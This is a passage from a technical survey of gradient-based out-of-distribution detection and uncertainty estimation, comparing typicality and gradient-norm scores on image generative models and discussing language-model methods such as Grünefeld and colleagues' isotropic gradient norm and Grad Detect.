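The comparison uses five image datasets, with a model trained on each and tested against the other four. Typicality, the forward-pass method in the comparison, measures how far an image's log-likelihood is from the training average in either direction. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the twenty dataset pairs, with each image scored individually. The VAE, a third kind of generative model, produced poor images.

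| Model | Typicality | Layer-wise gradient norms |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 72.6 | 85.2 |
| Diffusion | 70.4 | 72.6 |
| VAE | 50.0 | 54.2 |

On Glow, the gradient norms outperform typicality on 17 of the 20 dataset pairs. The AUROC of 99.67% for a model trained on ImageNet32 and tested on traffic signs needs caution, because it drops to 44.82% when a different statistical formula combines the same norms. Without that pair, the gradient norms would still have a large lead on Glow. On diffusion models, each method does better on ten pairs. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the case that started this line of research, the gradient norms reach only 55.74%, against 90.07% for typicality.

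Most layers in these models are convolutions, so their gradient norms have no simple product form. But if a segmentation network, which classifies every pixel, applies the same last-layer weight matrix at each position, the last-layer gradient norm of the uniform-target loss at one pixel is U · V, computed from that pixel's features and probabilities. A single forward pass then gives a score for every pixel. The same is true for each candidate box in an object detector that classifies boxes with a linear layer. If the losses are summed over pixels or boxes before the norm is taken, the norm no longer has this product form.

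### Language models

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a softmax over its vocabulary. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, ask how much the probability of the chosen token would vary if training had settled on slightly different weights. They call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt that more training data could remove. If g is the gradient of the probability with respect to all the weights, a small change in the weights from θ* to θ gives

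p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

The variance of p is then gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance of the weights. Computing Σ is infeasible for a large model, so Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. The variance becomes the squared L2 norm of g, and a high value means the model is uncertain. For an answer of several tokens, they average the token probabilities and take one gradient of the average.

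Replacing the covariance Σ with the identity can work better than estimating it from a narrow sample, as someone without the training data might have to do. In a test with a small text classifier, the identity gave a ranking closer to the one produced by the full data than covariances estimated from texts on one group of topics did, with a rank correlation of 0.979 against 0.920 to 0.962. Like GradNorm, however, the score depends on the scale that training happens to give each feature.

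At the last layer, the score for a single token c splits once more:

‖∂p_c/∂W‖₂² = ‖h‖₂² · p_c² · [(1 − p_c)² + Σ_{k≠c} p_k²]

With only two possible tokens, the output factor is 2[p_c(1 − p_c)]². Grünefeld and colleagues use p_c(1 − p_c) as a separate estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when a question has several valid answers. Here, the two estimates rank tokens identically unless the feature norm differs between tokens. Any other information has to come from earlier layers, as it did for the re-learning stress of 2018.

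On small synthetic problems, the gradient norm had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with a slow method that samples many plausible settings of the weights. Detecting wrong answers from real language models was much harder. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, a combination of the two estimates had the best mean AUROC of the methods compared, but it was only 63%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the combination was close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that the score responds to conflict between plausible answers and not to missing facts.

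*Grad Detect* uses the gradient's direction and discards its size. It computes how the model's weights would have to change for the model to begin its reply with a fixed word such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", whatever answer the model gave. In each layer, it compares the direction of that gradient with the average directions for questions the model had answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. A small network then classifies the similarities. The stated reason for ignoring size is that it fluctuates with the length of the text and with the vocabulary. *Grad Detect* reaches an AUROC of 81% to 86% on TriviaQA with eleven models, and it beats scores based on the model's confidence by 3 to 8 percentage points. However, it trains on labelled answers, which the gradient norm of Grünefeld and colleagues doesn't need, so the large difference between the two methods on TriviaQA can't be attributed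 to direction alone.

### From size to direction

*GradOrth* and GradPCA also use the gradient's direction, in their case for image classifiers. Both test whether a gradient points in the directions typical of the training data. Seleznova and colleagues give two reasons for this. In well-trained networks, the gradients of inputs from the same class tend to line up, so ID gradients occupy a small set of directions. Earlier work on features had also found that the angle between a vector and its projection separated OOD inputs better than the length of the part left over. Dauncey and colleagues argue against using direction for generative models, because training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero on familiar data and leaves its direction mostly to chance. The two positions are compatible because GradPCA differentiates a logit instead of the loss. Training doesn't push the logit's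 gradient towards zero, so its direction can stay informative on inputs that the network handles well.
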